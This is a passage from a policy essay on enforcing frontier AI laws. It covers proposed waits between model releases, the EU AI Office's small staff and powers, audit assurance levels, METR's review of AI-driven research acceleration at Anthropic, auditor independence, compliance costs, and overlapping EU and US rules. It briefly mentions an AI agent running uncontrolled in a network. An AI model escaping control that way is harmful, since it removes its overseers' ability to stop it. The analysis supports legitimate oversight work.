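
The effect of a 90-day wait on progress would depend on how much the companies relied on their newest model. Suppose a developer finishes a much stronger model every six months and immediately uses it to develop the next. If all progress stopped during the wait, each cycle would last nine months. In practice, staff could keep working with the previous model, so the delay would be shorter.

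This proposal also has a short sentence with several terms that need definitions:

- **"Much stronger."** If the law measured pretraining loss, OpenAI's o3 would hardly differ from GPT-4o, although it scored 22 points higher on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If it required a wait after a jump of 10 points on such an index, a developer could advance 9 points at a time. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.
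- **"Helps."** Designing the next model's training clearly counts. Summarising a research paper for an engineer, or grading the next model's answers, might not.
- **"The next one."** A fine-tuned version of the same model could count as a new model or as part of the old one.
- **The starting date.** The period could begin when training ends, when staff first use the model or when evaluators get access. If evaluators got access only on day 50 of a 60-day wait, most of the time would be wasted.

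OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the September call. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. That criticism fits the rest of the plan better than it fits the wait. An established company can pay for assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new rival can, whereas the wait falls on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. However, a developer outside the law's reach could use the wait to catch up.

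Regulators would also need to know what happens inside the company before release. The Code already requires a developer to tell the AI Office how it has used a model to develop other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. But that report is normally due when the model goes on the market, and by then the developer may have been using the model for months to help build its successor.

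## Checking compliance with a small regulator

A developer's report to the AI Office is useful only if an official there can judge its quality. The Code of Practice requires at least five random samples from each relevant test, which an official can check by counting. It is harder to decide whether the tests were "state-of-the-art", because the official has to know what other developers do, what tools an attacker would have, and whether the testers gave up too soon. Officials have to make similar judgments about words like "appropriate" and "material" for each new model.

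Suppose 15 developers each release four models a year and assess the Code's four listed risks for each one, producing 240 assessments. An official who needs ten minutes to confirm that an assessment has all its required parts could check them all in 40 hours. Judging whether they are adequate would take 2,400 days of expert time, or about 11 people working full-time, if each assessment needs ten working days. The Code's relief for models that are "similarly safe or safer" would reduce the total, although someone would also have to check that those models qualify.

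### The Commission's powers and its 36 staff

The Commission has been able to enforce the GPAI duties since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists what it can now do through the AI Office:

- request information and documents
- obtain access to a model and evaluate it
- require the developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk
- in serious cases, request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model
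- impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

A developer can also be fined for ignoring a request, giving inaccurate information or withholding access to a model. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with turnover above €500 million. But the size of the fine matters less if the company is unlikely to be caught. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion could save €30 million by cutting its tests short. Leaving its reputation aside, it would profit from cheating if the chance of receiving the maximum fine of €600 million were below 5%. If the Commission would realistically impose only €60 million, that threshold rises to 50%.

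The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then, and took the requests as a sign that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

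Sources differ on how many people do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34, out of 145 in the whole office. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gives a combined total of 71 for the two teams. Before enforcement began, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

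The figure of 36 is therefore about right, but it almost certainly covers only the AI safety unit, whose staff are best placed to judge a cyber test. About 70 is a fairer estimate of how many people might work on a case, although the compliance team presumably also handles other parts of the Act.

Soares reports that the Commission has only proposed 38 additional posts, which still depend on the 2027 budget. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, instead described them as a team that the EU had just rolled out. In July, the European Commission (2026) advertised for staff in both units on contracts that initially last one year and can be extended to six, so a complicated investigation could easily outlast the first contract of the person running it.

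The EU AI Office is usually compared with the UK's AI Safety Institute. Around the start of 2025, the German MEP Axel Voss said that about 30 people were implementing the AI Act, while the institute had more than 150, although Britain had no AI law to enforce. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and that at least two of the Office's staff had moved there. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising GPAI models by 2030.

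The AI Office also has outside help from a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These part-time advisers could help officials decide which models to look at, but they can't replace people who run tests every day.

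### Six ways of checking

A regulator with 40 or 70 people has to choose carefully what to check. The methods below are in rough order of increasing cost and thoroughness.

| Method | What the regulator needs | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Time to read | Missing subjects, weak promises, changes between versions | Whether the company does what it wrote |
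| Incident reports | Somebody to receive them and follow up | Accidents that the company noticed and thought it had to report | Unnoticed failures and events outside the legal definition |
| Whistleblowers | A secure channel and legal protection | Concealment and overruled warnings | Anything that no employee knows about or dares to report |
| Independent audits | Competent auditors and a way to check them | Gaps between a company's plan and its practice | A weak plan that the company follows, and later changes |
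| Evaluators inside the company | Skilled people for months, with wide access | Unreleased models, internal data, differences between private and public claims | Whatever the company keeps from them |
| Direct testing by government | Experts, secure computers and the model itself | What the model can do, whatever the company says about it | How the company uses the model, and abilities the testers fail to bring out |

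Published documents are easy to collect but take time to read. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's report, which covered six months and was 186 pages long. If 15 developers each published two such reports a year, officials would have 5,580 pages to read. The report did disclose an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. An outsider would probably never have found the gap, but readers could learn about it only once Anthropic had noticed it.

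In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes making such documents more useful by having developers disclose the decisions behind their results. Lena points out that a developer decides what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but doesn't have to disclose these as decisions. A public taxonomy would list such choices without prescribing an answer. This would improve the documents with little effort, because an official could see at once which companies had stopped testing early, though not whether they had stopped too early.

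New York will require incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027, while California already requires them within 15 days. The shorter deadline is better if an AI agent is still running uncontrolled in someone's network. The longer one gives engineers time to find out what happened, so the report should be more informative. A regulator could ask for a few lines within three days and a full account later.

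Fast reporting helps only if the regulator reads the reports promptly. New York's office is small, and if a report sits unread there for two weeks, the state loses the benefit of setting a shorter deadline than California's. A deadline also doesn't help if the event falls outside the definition of a reportable event, as California decided the Hugging Face breach did.

### Protecting people who give evidence

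A small regulator can learn from a single engineer's message which of 5,580 pages to doubt. The AI Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, complaints, and firms that build on other companies' models. According to McNeil, the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers. Relying on tips costs little compared with sending in a team of evaluators, but a regulator can't plan around tips because they may never come.

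Informants also need to know what will happen to their evidence. A company under investigation normally has a right to see the case against it, and an internal message may identify the employee who passed it on, even without a name. For example, a message describing a meeting of six people would narrow the search to those who attended.

Protection for informants is one of the points in dispute over the Commission's draft rules for enforcement proceedings. In its November 2026 *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute broadly supported the draft's safeguards on access to the file and its limitation periods, which determine how long the Commission has to act. But it asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of the parties on time limits. The disagreement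 is over details, and the draft covers AI systems rather than GPAI models, so it would not directly govern a case about a developer's Article 55 duties. The question of informants would come up in such a case too, and it matters because an office with 38 safety staff needs people who already know about a problem to come forward.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits can range from an afternoon with a checklist to months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much to trust it. The paper defines an audit as a process in which outside experts, with secure access to non-public information, verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

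| Level | Access and trust | What an auditor can conclude | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best current practice; proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's word | A broader view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
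| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted | Greater confidence about systems and internal processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any significant way | Not yet feasible |

Auditors' access can include a model's internals, training processes, governance records, records of how the company divides its compute, and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors more access for higher-level and broader audits. Some of the most sensitive material might go only to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

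Even a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies often change their models and the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend periodic deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, a new review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. Each audit report should state the conditions under which its findings remain valid.

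Illinois will require an independent audit once a year from 2028. A developer that releases a model every two months would release about six between audits. Yearly audits are suited to checking whether a company follows its own framework, as Illinois requires, because the framework should change more slowly than the models. They are much less suited to judging the safety of the newest model. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice, so a company couldn't pass just by keeping weak promises.

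AAL-2 is probably the highest level a law could require in the next few years. Requiring AAL-4 today would only lead auditors to claim a certainty nobody can provide.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public example of a deep check on a single question. The nonprofit evaluator assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research, because a large speed-up would make yearly reviews too slow.

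Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

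METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

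When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, a company that now progresses at twice its old rate would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also highlights METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

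The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR was able to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely.

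Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help other companies do it. But the same reason could justify withholding almost anything embarrassing about the company's research. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have reached a different answer. A regulator with a legal right to the full text could test the interpretation without giving the evidence to competitors.

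METR's access was useful for checking a narrower claim, about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the speed-up was considerable but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

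Because 1.97 is below two, the public sentence could be literally true and still mislead readers. Nobody could have discovered this from the public report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

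Repeating this kind of work for every developer would take a lot of people. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on one question at one company. If each of the Code's four listed risks took as long at each of 15 companies, the total would be about 1,650 person-weeks a year. The AI Office's 38 safety staff, working 44 weeks each, have 1,672 person-weeks, so this work would take almost all their time. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Even a team of three at each of 15 companies would require 45 people.

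The Office could manage three or four in-depth checks a year at the companies with the strongest models, and rely on documents and tips for the rest. This would give other developers a reason to keep their records in order, provided they couldn't predict which questions officials would ask.

### When the company pays the auditor

Private auditors could do much of the work that a small regulator can't, but if AI developers pay for their own audits, the auditors have a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor has five developers as clients, each paying $2 million a year. If it writes a damning report and the developer switches to a more lenient auditor, it loses a fifth of its income, and the other four clients will notice. An auditor under this pressure can avoid criticizing a client without lying. It can confirm that a framework covers all ten required subjects and that somebody signed each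 page, without asking whether the tests were any good.

Brundage and colleagues take the danger seriously and propose several safeguards:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers.
- Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- People would have to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, in either direction.
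- Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's.
- An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check. For example, a regulator could collect a levy from developers, choose the auditors and pay them itself. That would address the five-client problem more directly than disclosure, which only makes the problem visible.

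These safeguards draw on the same few experts. Lawfare notes that even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models than work in the responsible unit. A two-year waiting period would protect auditors' independence but exclude some of the best-qualified people, and an auditor of auditors would need its own experts. Many of the people who wrote the proposal also work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if governments adopted it. This is a reason for someone else to write the accreditation rules, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

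Even without a fee, an evaluator can depend on the company it assesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", and said that evaluators should not own shares in, or depend on, the company they assess. Yet METR depends on Anthropic for that access, and an evaluator that expects to return next year has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

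So far, METR doesn't look captured. Besides its criticism of the August report, METR (2026) had concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion on automated research. It objected to a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, which it thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. But a company that lets its critics publish is easier to check. The law matters more for a company that would rather keep them out, because the Commission's power to demand a model and documents is then more useful than any voluntary agreement.

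### Signs that a regime is checked only on paper

Several of the following signs together would suggest that officials are checking documents and not much else. One sign alone proves little, because a year without incident reports, for instance, might have had no incidents to report.

- The regulator can give the number of frameworks it has received but can't name one that it sent back.
- Journalists report serious incidents that never appear in the official count, because they fall outside the definition or because nobody filed a report.
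- Every audit finds that the developer has "substantially complied", and developers tend to change auditors after a critical one.
- All the test results come from tests that the developer chose, ran and decided when to stop.
- Published frameworks contain fewer dates and numbers after each revision.
- Officials have the power to examine a model but never use it. The Commission has had this power only since August 2026, so its absence from the record would mean more in 2028 than it does now.
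- Nobody outside the company has compared its public risk report with the private version.
- Redactions cover the evidence for the main conclusion, and no regulator has read the full text.
- The officials who understand a case leave before it ends.

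## Cutting cost and overlap in rules already in force

Governments began trimming AI rules before regulators had much chance to enforce them. The EU amended its AI Act six days before the Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose AI models took effect, and New York rewrote its AI law nine months before that law's start date. Whether such cuts are worth making depends partly on what the duties cost, and there are very few estimates of that.

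### What the duties cost a developer

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is probably the most detailed public estimate of compliance costs for GPAI models. The non-profit, which wanted stricter rules, based its estimate on the European Parliament's draft of the Act, which it considered the toughest version then under negotiation. The final Act imposes different duties.

The group based what it called back-of-the-envelope calculations on salaries, expert interviews, and costs from industries such as cars and medical devices. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it assumed five extra staff would work for three months at San Francisco salaries. It also assumed testing would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute.

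| Training compute | In-house testing | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality system | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The group called these costs negligible, but the percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The €234 million total for the 10^25 model includes about €192 million for chips and other hardware that the company can reuse. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such a model at only "tens of millions of Euros". If training costs €30 million, the same €981,000 is 3.3% of it, about eight times the share in the table. €981,000 is still a modest amount for a company at the frontier.

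The estimate also treats every cost as a cost per model. About €330,000 of it is for a quality management system, the company's internal procedures for following the law, which a developer can mostly reuse for its next model. For a company that releases four 10^25 models in a year, setting up the system once would reduce the bill from €3.9 million to €2.9 million. The company would still have to test each new model and keep its documents up to date after release.

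Delay could cost far more than any of this. Suppose a model would earn €1 billion over the year before its successor replaces it. If testing delays its release by four weeks and the successor still arrives on time, the developer loses about €77 million in revenue, almost 80 times the compliance bill. If the tests run alongside other preparations, it may lose nothing. American environmental reviews show how long regulatory delays can be. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a government report which found that an environmental impact statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million but took 1,675 days on average.

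There are no good figures on the burden of the GPAI duties as enacted. No developer appears to have published how much it has spent on them since August 2025, or how long they have delayed a release. The savings that politicians quote are for other things. Eunews (2025) reports an estimate of at least €225 million a year, which is for simplifying smaller firms' technical documents on high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) presentation gives a figure of €5 billion by 2029, which covers a package of digital laws, including those on data and cybersecurity.

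### Do complex rules favour large companies?

The Future Society's own numbers support the common complaint that compliance costs weigh more heavily on developers of smaller models. Between the smallest and largest models in the table, investment rises 33-fold but compliance costs rise only 1.7-fold, so the developer of the smallest model pays about 19 times as large a share of its investment. Costs like these can drive small firms out of a market. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper finding that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, led about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to leave.

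But the GDPR applies to tiny app makers, while the heaviest GPAI duties mostly don't. A developer whose model was trained with 10^24 FLOP is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and far below the American one, so it would not normally have to do the detailed safety testing behind the 1.34% figure. California also exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties. A company just above that limit that released four models a year would spend roughly 1% of its revenue on compliance at the table's highest cost.

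The complaint is stronger for a well-funded start-up in Europe, because the AI Act applies regardless of revenue. The Code of Practice reduces the start-up's paperwork somewhat, but the start-up still has to test its model.

Finding out whether a law applies can also be expensive. Suppose 5,000 firms adapt other companies' models, and each pays a lawyer €10,000 to confirm that it has no systemic-risk duties. Together they would spend €50 million without making anything safer. By comparison, the duties themselves would cost €60 million a year if 15 developers each tested four models annually at €1 million per model. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo similarly argues that unclear rules favour companies that can pay for legal advice and afford to wait.

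Complexity does more damage in a law's trigger than in its duties, because thousands of firms, most of them small, must check whether the trigger applies to them, while only the developers it selects must carry out the duties. A 100-page code for 15 companies need not burden a firm of thirty people if the firm can tell from the first page that the code doesn't apply to it.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

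The AI Omnibus is the largest attempt so far to simplify an AI law. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and said it would help companies while keeping the AI Act's main provisions. It adds bans on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent and on those that create child sexual abuse material. Most of its other changes fall into four groups.

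| Kind of change | Main examples | What companies save |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products | Time, but little of the eventual work |
| Lighter duties | A short documentation form and lower maximum fines for mid-sized firms | Paperwork and some financial risk |
| Less duplication | Machinery leaves the Act's main high-risk rules; the Commission can switch off duties that another product law already imposes | A second assessment of the same product |
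| One supervisor | The AI Office alone supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own GPAI model | Dealing with several national authorities |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Caroli's *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* argued at the proposal stage that the missing authorities were the bigger problem. Standards are voluntary, and a company can show compliance without them, but the Act can't work without somebody to enforce it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". If a company spends €400,000 on compliance 16 months later than planned, it saves about €27,000 in interest at 5% a year, plus whatever it would have spent on upkeep in the meantime. It saves much more only if standards arrive and make the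 work easier.

**Lighter duties.** The Omnibus extends several concessions for small firms to "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They can document a high-risk system on a simplified form, which certification bodies must accept. Their maximum fine is now the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, instead of the higher. For most breaches of the rules on AI systems, those limits are €15 million and 3%, so a company with a turnover of €100 million now risks at most €3 million. Under the Omnibus, all companies that provide or use AI systems must support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

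Some of these changes cut duplicate work with little loss of protection. For example, a hospital that has already assessed an AI system's effects on privacy can refer to that assessment when it assesses the effects on fundamental rights. The Commission must also request technical standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together. It can limit a duty under the Act only where another product law gives at least equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify those cases, so much of the saving depends on decisions it hasn't made yet.

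**One supervisor.** The AI Office supervises both ChatGPT and the model inside it because OpenAI develops both. This arrangement has exceptions for systems in areas such as critical infrastructure, policing and finance. If a recruitment firm builds a CV sorter on the same model, a national authority still supervises the sorter. The AI Office also takes over supervision of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Digital package* says this will let the Office align its priorities under the AI Act with those under the Digital Services Act.

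### What it left alone

None of the 43 points amending the AI Act changes Articles 51 to 55, which cover the classification of GPAI models and their developers' main duties. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP had to do the same testing, risk reduction and reporting after 27 July as before. The most closely related change is that the Commission can no longer give a code of practice formal legal approval, but must publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

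The Omnibus gave the AI Office more power over the systems it supervises. The Office can now enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to keep data. It can also accept a company's commitments and make them legally binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. It can also recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

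These powers cover AI systems and are separate from the Commission's powers over models. But a case about ChatGPT could easily raise questions about the model inside it, and the same Office would handle both. The Office's staff was already small, and it now has more work. The European Parliament and Council wrote into the law that the Office should receive "adequate resources", but made this subject to the normal budget procedure, so extra staff are not guaranteed.

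### Too little simplification, or too much

Politico interviewed 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the EU's simplification drive as a whole, and many found it too slow, too costly and too complicated (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). Simplifying a law also creates work, because everyone who learned the old text must learn the new one. Researchers writing for Jean Monnet Saar found the proposed amendments hard to understand even for scholars who had studied the field for years, and The Good Lobby (2026) thought the final version might have made matters more complicated.

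Trade unions object most to the change for machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a forklift that uses AI to detect a coming collision and brake. If it fails to recognise a worker, the driver and the union will want to know whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The AI Act would have required the manufacturer to keep records that could show this. The machinery law currently has no equivalent requirement, and the Commission must add one that applies by August 2028. Ståhl and Romani fear that the new requirement will be weaker, and point out that technical standards can't fill the gap because they explain how to meet legal duties but can't create them.

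If the Commission finishes on time, forklift makers will face AI rules on the same day as makers of lifts. These duties would have started in August 2027 under the original Act, but the Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 for other products as well. A larger risk than delay is that nobody yet knows how closely the new rules must "reflect" the old ones.

Rights groups think the whole exercise was a mistake. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis with Amnesty International and seven other organisations, calls it deregulation under the name of simplification, with weak evidence and no proper impact assessment. The Commission had proposed ending public registration for systems that are used in high-risk areas but that companies themselves judge not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept the registration but cut the information it has to contain, which leaves outsiders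 less to check. AlgorithmWatch also warns that reopening a law before it applies sets a precedent, because companies can then treat the period before a law's start date as a second chance to weaken it.

Raposo has almost the opposite complaint, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's main problems are in its design, such as unfinished standards that are supposed to suit hospitals, schools and police forces alike. Moving the dates only prolongs companies' uncertainty. She supports the ban on sexual images because it fixed a specific problem, and wishes lawmakers had written the rest the same way.

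Raposo is largely right about the high-risk duties, where the biggest change was to when they apply. Her description fits the AI Office's new powers and the removal of machinery less well, because both change who enforces what. She also criticises the 10^25 FLOP threshold because, she argues, only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it. This criticism is weaker, because those developers are the ones that need to know, and a small firm can usually tell that its models are thousands of times below the threshold.

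Both she and AlgorithmWatch have a good case against the delay. It left people without the Act's protection for another 12 or 16 months, and companies will still have to do nearly all the work. It would have been better to reduce the work and keep the protection, but lawmakers would have had to decide which duties were unnecessary.

More changes may follow. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* describes a wider "digital fitness check", planned for early 2027, of how the EU's digital laws work together. The review should be able to find duplication that is hard to see when examining one law at a time. But companies that expect further amendments have a reason to put off spending on existing duties, including those for GPAI models.

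### Three states with one template

American developers worry more about overlap between governments than about overlap between laws. New York dealt with much of this overlap in March 2026 by replacing the RAISE Act's definitions with California's, and Illinois then used the same definitions. A developer can now calculate its training compute and revenue once to learn whether it counts as a large developer in all three states.

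A company can handle the remaining differences at little cost by following the strictest version of each rule. A safety framework detailed enough for New York should also satisfy California, and an incident report sent within 72 hours meets California's 15-day limit. The main extra expense is Illinois's yearly audit, which doesn't duplicate any other state's requirement.

New York gave up two provisions with opposite effects to get this simplicity. One was the minimum of $100 million in compute costs. According to O'Keefe and Frazier, 10^26 operations cost roughly that much in 2023, so the minimum would have excluded more models as computing got cheaper. Dropping it kept those models covered, but New York replaced it with California's $500 million revenue condition, which exempts some companies that the old wording would have included.

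New York may have lost more by dropping the other provision, which covered distilled models. The change gave developers a simpler definition but removed the state's only direct way to regulate a small model distilled from a dangerous one.

A government that copies another's definition also copies its mistakes. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at that level misses them in California, New York and Illinois. Suppose each of two governments misses 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of dangerous models will escape both. But if the second government has copied the first one's test, both will miss the same 20%, and the second law will add paperwork without catching any more dangerous models.

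### The federal bills

A national law could replace the state laws or add to them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, but they differ in how much they would leave for the states to do.

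| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Likely role for state laws |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Large: the states would still supply most of the binding duties |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before release | Smaller: frameworks, incident reports and audits would add to the federal check |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, and liability for some harms | Large at first, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start |

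Any of them would need to define "stronger." A state law might require an incident report within 72 hours and carry a small fine, while a federal rule allowed 15 days and carried a large one. The state's deadline would survive if a court compared the two laws duty by duty, but it might not if the court compared them as a whole. Until someone settled the question, companies would probably have to follow both.

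A single national rule that replaced the state laws would be simpler. Developers would write one set of documents, and one office could employ the few experts who can judge them. Three states now have to compete for those experts. But a bad definition, or a regulator that lost interest, would then leave the whole country unprotected.

The events of 2026 give some support to having more than one regime. The break-in at Hugging Face fell outside California's definition of a reportable incident, but the EU had written a different law, and the Commission began asking about the break-in under the AI Act. The EU's lower threshold also covers models that the three states' laws don't. The Commission may still decide that the Act doesn't apply to tests, but even then the dispute will have exposed a gap that EU and US lawmakers can fix.

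The value of a second regime depends on what it adds. One that costs 15 developers €1 million a year each is worth the €15 million total if it lowers the yearly chance of a €100 billion disaster by about 0.015 percentage points, or one in 6,700. A law with its own trigger and its own inspectors might plausibly do that, but a fourth state law with California's definitions and a two-person office probably wouldn't.

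Governments could cut much of the cost of their rules while keeping most of the benefit if they used the same forms but still made their own decisions. For instance, a developer could send the same incident form to every regulator on the same day, and each government would still decide which models to cover and how to respond to the report. Similarly, federal lawmakers could set minimum requirements and let states exceed them, as long as states accepted federal documents that already contained the information they needed.

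### Letting AI do the paperwork

All of these reforms take the cost of a given duty as fixed. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the argument over regulation, think this cost could fall sharply because AI systems will do much of the compliance work. AI agents could test other models for weaknesses, watch for security incidents, draft transparency reports, follow changes in the law and answer a regulator's letters. If so, lawmakers could require more safety without raising costs, or lower costs without reducing safety.

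They propose a way to use this in deciding when a law begins. Under an "automatability trigger", a duty would start only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting certain models without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in compute to train and that made a novice 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or cut the cost by half. Checking this now takes human experts, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small one. So the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed which:

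- could tell whether the law covered a model
- wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- was available to every affected firm on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model
- produced a summary that people could easily check

This trigger would limit how much any company pays to comply, whereas a compute threshold limits only which companies pay. AI companies would also learn from it that they could sell such a test. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that firms that use an approved tool properly might face fewer inspections, or be presumed to have complied unless a regulator shows with evidence that they hadn't.

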